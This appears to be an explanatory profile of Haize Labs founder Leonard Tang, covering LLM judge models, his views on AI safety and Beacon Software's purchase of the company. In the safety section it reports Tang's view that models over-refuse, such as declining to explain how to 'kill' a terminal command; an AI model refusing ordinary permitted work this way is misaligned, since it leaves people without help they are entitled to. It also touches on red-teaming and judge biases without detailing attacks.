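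Haize Labs trained two small reward models in 2025, j1-micro and j1-nano. Both use an idea from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in which the judge first writes criteria for the particular answer and then assesses the answer against them. For the late parcel, one criterion might be that the reply applies the three-day rule, and another that it states the right amount. In RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. On this test, j1-micro scored 80.7% with only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. AI Engineer gives 80.1% for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini. Tang told the audience that the smaller j1-nano had "similar numbers", but the company's public code page lists its score as 62.35%.

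Meta was also working on this problem in *J1* (2025), a separate project despite its name. It trained much larger judges, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to reason before deciding. One aim was to reduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always picked the first answer would be right half the time on a balanced test, and it would reverse its verdict whenever someone swapped the answers.

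Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) extended this work to images in *MJ1*. They found that AI judges of images often failed to base their decisions on what the images showed, so they required their model to list what it saw, identify what each answer claimed, and check those claims against the image before scoring. During training, they also penalised it for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of the order in which it appears. Even without training, requiring these steps raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 points on reasoning about images. The trained model reached 77.0% on MMRB2, a benchmark for such judges, ahead of Google's far larger Gemini 3 Pro. It still got nearly a quarter of the comparisons wrong, so a developer who used it to train another model would be training that model on many incorrect judgments.

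The company's later project, TournO, also deals with tasks that have no answer key. Its name suggests a tournament, in which a judge compares answers with each other instead of marking each one separately. *Tournament Style RL*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method of this kind. The researchers ranked a small set of reference answers of varying quality before training, then scored new answers by comparison.

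Comparing answers avoids one common error, where a judge scores everything too high by the same amount. If answers that deserve 6 and 7 get 8 and 9, the better one still wins. Comparison doesn't correct a judge's preference for long or confident answers, and it can introduce position bias, which arises only when a judge sees answers side by side.

### What Tang says about AI safety

Tang says that what counts as a failure of safety, like a failure of reliability, depends on the application. On The Cognitive Revolution he called safety "a context-specific thing" and said that AI developers had been too heavy-handed in applying the same rules to everyone. He made an exception for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which he thought no model should produce. Otherwise, he said, models refused too much in some areas and too little in others. His example of refusing too much was a model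 that won't explain how to "kill" a command in a computer terminal, which means stopping it. He expected developers to keep overshooting in both directions before they found a balance, and to repeat the process for each field that used AI.

He also doubted that models would become safe just by becoming more capable. When the host suggested that safety and capability tended to go together, Tang replied that his colleagues had found one type of attack that worked better on bigger models. That finding doesn't settle the general question, and one of those colleagues cited research in which larger models learned to resist attacks more efficiently. But the finding does support testing each new model, a service Haize Labs sold.

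OpenAI had rated o1 a "medium" risk, which Tang thought was fair under the company's own definitions. He noted that the rating depended heavily on what the model could do, not just on how well OpenAI controlled it, and said o1 could not yet produce concrete plans for a new biological or chemical weapon.

Tang said less about who should check the developers. The host asked whether outside testers were protected if they wanted to speak out about something dangerous they had found. Tang said it was "too early to tell", because neither regulators nor nonprofits had worked out the right process. He added that if audits became compulsory, it would be in everyone's interest for somebody to announce such findings early, but he didn't say whether audits should be compulsory.

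In the podcast and the 2025 talk, Tang took no position on whether AI could cause human extinction or whether developers should slow down. He came closest when he explained that Verdict's methods for grading chatbots drew on research into how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a worry he mentioned only as the source of those methods.

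## Why did Beacon buy Haize Labs, and what is Tang's job now?

Beacon Software bought Haize Labs because it wanted researchers who could make AI dependable in the ordinary business software it owns. Beacon announced the purchase on 17 September 2026 without disclosing the terms. Haize Labs' staff became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group, which Tang runs as vice president of AI research. His co-founder Steve Li moved to Beacon with him.

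Tang's main responsibility is what Beacon calls its AI operating system, a shared set of AI tools that it installs in the software companies it buys. Dina reported that Tang would lead this system. The Canadian news site BetaKit, in *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026), reported that his group would "help lead" its development and deployment. BetaKit's account is probably more accurate, because Beacon had the system before Tang arrived. In Beacon Software's *Beacon Raises $225M Series C to Bring AI to the Everyday Economy*, from June 2026, one of Beacon's investors was already praising it for "repeatedly modernizing the businesses they acquire".

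### What Beacon does

Beacon is a holding company in Toronto. Nilam Ganenthiran, a former president of the grocery delivery company Instacart, founded and runs it. Beacon buys established, profitable software companies in fields that the technology industry tends to overlook, and adds AI to their products. At the time of the sale it owned 45 such companies, serving recreation, utilities, education, government, manufacturing and other fields. Together they had more than 22,000 businesses and institutions as customers.

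Investors call this kind of business a roll-up, a company that buys many small firms and runs them together. Private equity firms also do this, often by borrowing heavily, cutting costs and selling within a few years. *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ganenthiran has pitched Beacon as the opposite of private equity, and that Beacon was buying roughly one company a week. That pace fits BetaKit's figures of a little over 30 companies in June and 45 fourteen weeks later.

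The value of a roll-up like this depends on how AI affects each company's profits. Suppose Beacon pays $12 million, six times annual profit, for a company that earns $2 million a year. At the same multiple, the company is worth $18 million if AI features raise its profit to $3 million, but only $9 million if the features make mistakes, customers leave, and profit falls to $1.5 million. Many of Beacon's companies have had the same customers for decades, and that loyalty is a large part of what Beacon pays for. A faulty assistant could cost Beacon more than the assistant was likely to earn.

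Beacon has plenty of money for further purchases. It had raised a total of $335 million after an earlier round, according to Law360's *AI Holding Biz Beacon Software Closes $250M Funding Round*, and it raised another $225 million in June 2026. In November, the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board invested $50 million, which helped lift the June round to $425 million, according to Nichols (2026) in *CPPIB takes $50-million USD stake in AI holding firm Beacon Software*. Together with the earlier total, that makes about $760 million.

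Beacon has also kept buying companies. In October it acquired Ganaz, a Seattle company that makes payroll and personnel software for farms, according to *Seattle farmworker payroll startup Ganaz acquired as CEO Hannah Freeman steps away* (Stiffler, 2026). If Beacon puts its AI system into each new company, Tang's group has to understand another kind of software each time.

### Every product needs its own definition of a correct answer

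Beacon gives campgrounds as one example of its customers. A family might ask a campground's AI assistant for a site from Friday to Monday, when Site 12 has one booking that ends on Friday and another that starts on Monday. The site is free because campgrounds sell nights, and the family needs only Friday, Saturday and Sunday nights. An assistant that counted days would find conflicts on Friday and Monday and turn the family away.

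An LLM judge could easily miss this mistake. If its instructions say only that the assistant must never double-book a site, the refusal looks correct. Someone who knows campgrounds has to add that one guest can arrive on the day another leaves. They would also have to supply rules on trailer lengths, dogs and late cancellations, some of which vary by campground.

None of these rules would help with farm payroll. Suppose a worker picks 200 buckets of fruit in a 40-hour week at $3 a bucket, in a state with a minimum wage of $17 an hour. The buckets come to $600, but 40 hours at the minimum wage come to $680, so the farm owes the worker another $80. An assistant that answered "$600" would have multiplied correctly but given the wrong pay. The law sets the right answer here, and neither the farm nor the software company can change it.

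Union elections pose a further difficulty because the software must not answer some questions. TrueBallot, which runs elections for unions and other organisations, promises strict impartiality and confidentiality. An assistant for such an election could explain how to replace a lost ballot, but it could not recommend a candidate. It also should not describe one candidate more warmly than another, which a tester would notice only by comparing many replies. Confidentiality also limits monitoring of the assistant, because a voter might mention their choice in a conversation, and monitoring that conversation could break the secrecy of the ballot.

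The search for failures can stay much the same across all three products, but the rules have to change. The first priority for Tang's group is AI infrastructure that Beacon's companies can reuse, because sharing it lowers the cost for each company. If a testing system costs $900,000 to build and experts charge $20,000 to write the rules for one company, a company on its own would pay $920,000. If 45 companies shared the system, each would pay $40,000.

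Beacon can also see failures that its customers can't. If a campground's assistant has 50 conversations a month and gets one in a hundred wrong, the owner will see no mistakes in about 60% of months (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Across 500 campgrounds with the same assistant, the same failure rate would produce about 250 mistakes a month, enough to show a pattern. This works only if the campgrounds let Beacon examine their conversations and the assistant behaves similarly at each one.

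### The reasons they gave

Ganenthiran wrote on LinkedIn that the fastest way to bring AI to "the real economy" was through software that businesses already used and trusted. He said the hard part was making it "reliable enough that they can depend on it every day", and that Haize Labs did exactly this.

The first half of that argument is sensible. A campground owner is unlikely to hire a red team or compare language models, but may well switch on a new feature in the booking software. The software company also has the bookings, prices and customer records that an assistant would need. But the owner learned to trust that software when it did the same thing every time. A language model is less predictable, as Tang has pointed out for years, so that trust could make the owner slower to check its answers.

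Tang's reason for the sale was about who benefits from AI. In his statement, he said that the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, "will have no shortage of AI." He thought it was harder to make AI useful to businesses in the rest of the economy, where most people work. The Fortune 500 employ roughly 30 million people worldwide, while about 160 million people have jobs in the United States alone.

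This was a change of emphasis for Tang, who had been selling mainly to large businesses such as Deloitte. But he was already interested in smaller businesses before the sale. He wrote on LinkedIn that Haize Labs had run a free programme for them. BetaKit reported that the company had helped family restaurants and immigration law firms use AI, probably through the same programme, and that this work was part of what attracted Beacon.

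The free programme also shows why Tang might have needed a buyer like Beacon. Restaurants can't pay for weeks of expert testing, so Haize Labs could help a few at its own expense but could not build a business on that work. Beacon's companies already sell software to thousands of small organisations and can include the cost of testing in the price. Tang did not put it this way in his statement, but it fits what he said about wanting to reach small organisations.

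Beacon bought Haize Labs partly to hire its team, and BetaKit described the deal as a source of engineering talent. Experienced AI researchers can choose among employers better known than a holding company for campground and payroll software, so buying a whole team may have been easier than recruiting one. Beacon was also adding a new company almost every week, so if it had instead paid Haize Labs to test its products as an outside customer, it would have needed that help more or less permanently.

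Money may have mattered to Haize Labs too. Startups often plan for a seed round to last 18 months to two years, and Haize Labs had raised its seed round about two years before the sale. But it had only four staff in mid-2025, and $12.5 million can support a team that small for much longer. The public facts don't show whether the company needed a buyer or could have continued alone.

The two companies also shared an investor. General Catalyst led Haize Labs' seed round and co-led Beacon's June 2026 round with the investment firm HarbourVest, according to Osler's *Beacon Software in its US$225-million Series C financing*. A shared investor can easily introduce two companies, but this connection is not evidence that General Catalyst proposed the sale or pushed for it.

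### What changes when the tester joins the company

Other AI-testing companies have also sold themselves to businesses that build or use AI. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software for red-teaming AI applications. The networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, another testing company with Harvard roots, in 2024.

An acquisition's effect on existing customers depends heavily on the buyer's own business. A bank that uses Promptfoo's software to choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic is now using a test owned by one of the two competitors. The bank can reduce the risk by inspecting Promptfoo's published code, but it may still wonder which features the owner will improve first. Cisco doesn't compete with the leading model developers in this way, and it turned Robust Intelligence's technology into a product that it sells to other companies. Like Cisco, Beacon doesn't sell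 a leading language model of its own, but it bought Haize Labs mainly to improve the software of companies it owns.

Tang's group should be able to do better work inside Beacon. An outside tester usually sees a product for a few weeks, sends a report and may never learn what happened next, as Tang found when his team tested o1 for OpenAI. Inside Beacon, his group can ask the people who wrote the payroll rules what they meant, follow a fault until someone fixes it, and test again after each update. The incentives are also better in one respect, because Beacon loses money if faults remain, while Haize Labs made money by finding faults and selling the remedy.

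But the group now has to judge a system its own leader is responsible for delivering. If a test turns up a serious problem a week before a launch, Tang has to weigh the delay as well as the danger. Large companies often avoid this conflict by having testers report to someone who doesn't run the product. Beacon may do this too, but according to the published descriptions of Tang's job, the same group handles both the research and the rollout.

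The sale also makes it harder for Tang to offer the outside AI audits he had planned for Haize Labs. His group can't independently audit Beacon's products because Beacon owns it. It could still audit other companies, but competitors of Beacon's 45 businesses would have good reason to refuse, since an auditor sees how a product works and where it fails.

It is unclear whether Beacon still gives existing customers the support that Haize Labs did. Before the sale, Haize Labs worked closely with each customer's staff, according to AI Engineer. It audited their data, built agents, compared the results with human experts' judgments on cases the system had not seen, and taught the staff to take over. It then kept improving the system as people used it. Customers can still use the published version of Verdict without Beacon's help, but the continuing support is harder to replace. It is also unclear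 whether Tang's group still tests new models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

The price is also unknown, so it isn't clear how well the founders did from the sale. If Haize Labs' investors had put in a total of $13.55 million and had the usual right to be repaid first, a $15 million sale would have left less than $1.5 million for the founders and staff. At $100 million, the value that 36Kr reported in 2024, the investors would have made more by giving up that right and taking their percentage of the price, and most of the money would probably have gone to the founders and staff. If Tang received Beacon shares in the deal, his reward would also depend on how well Beacon's companies do with AI.
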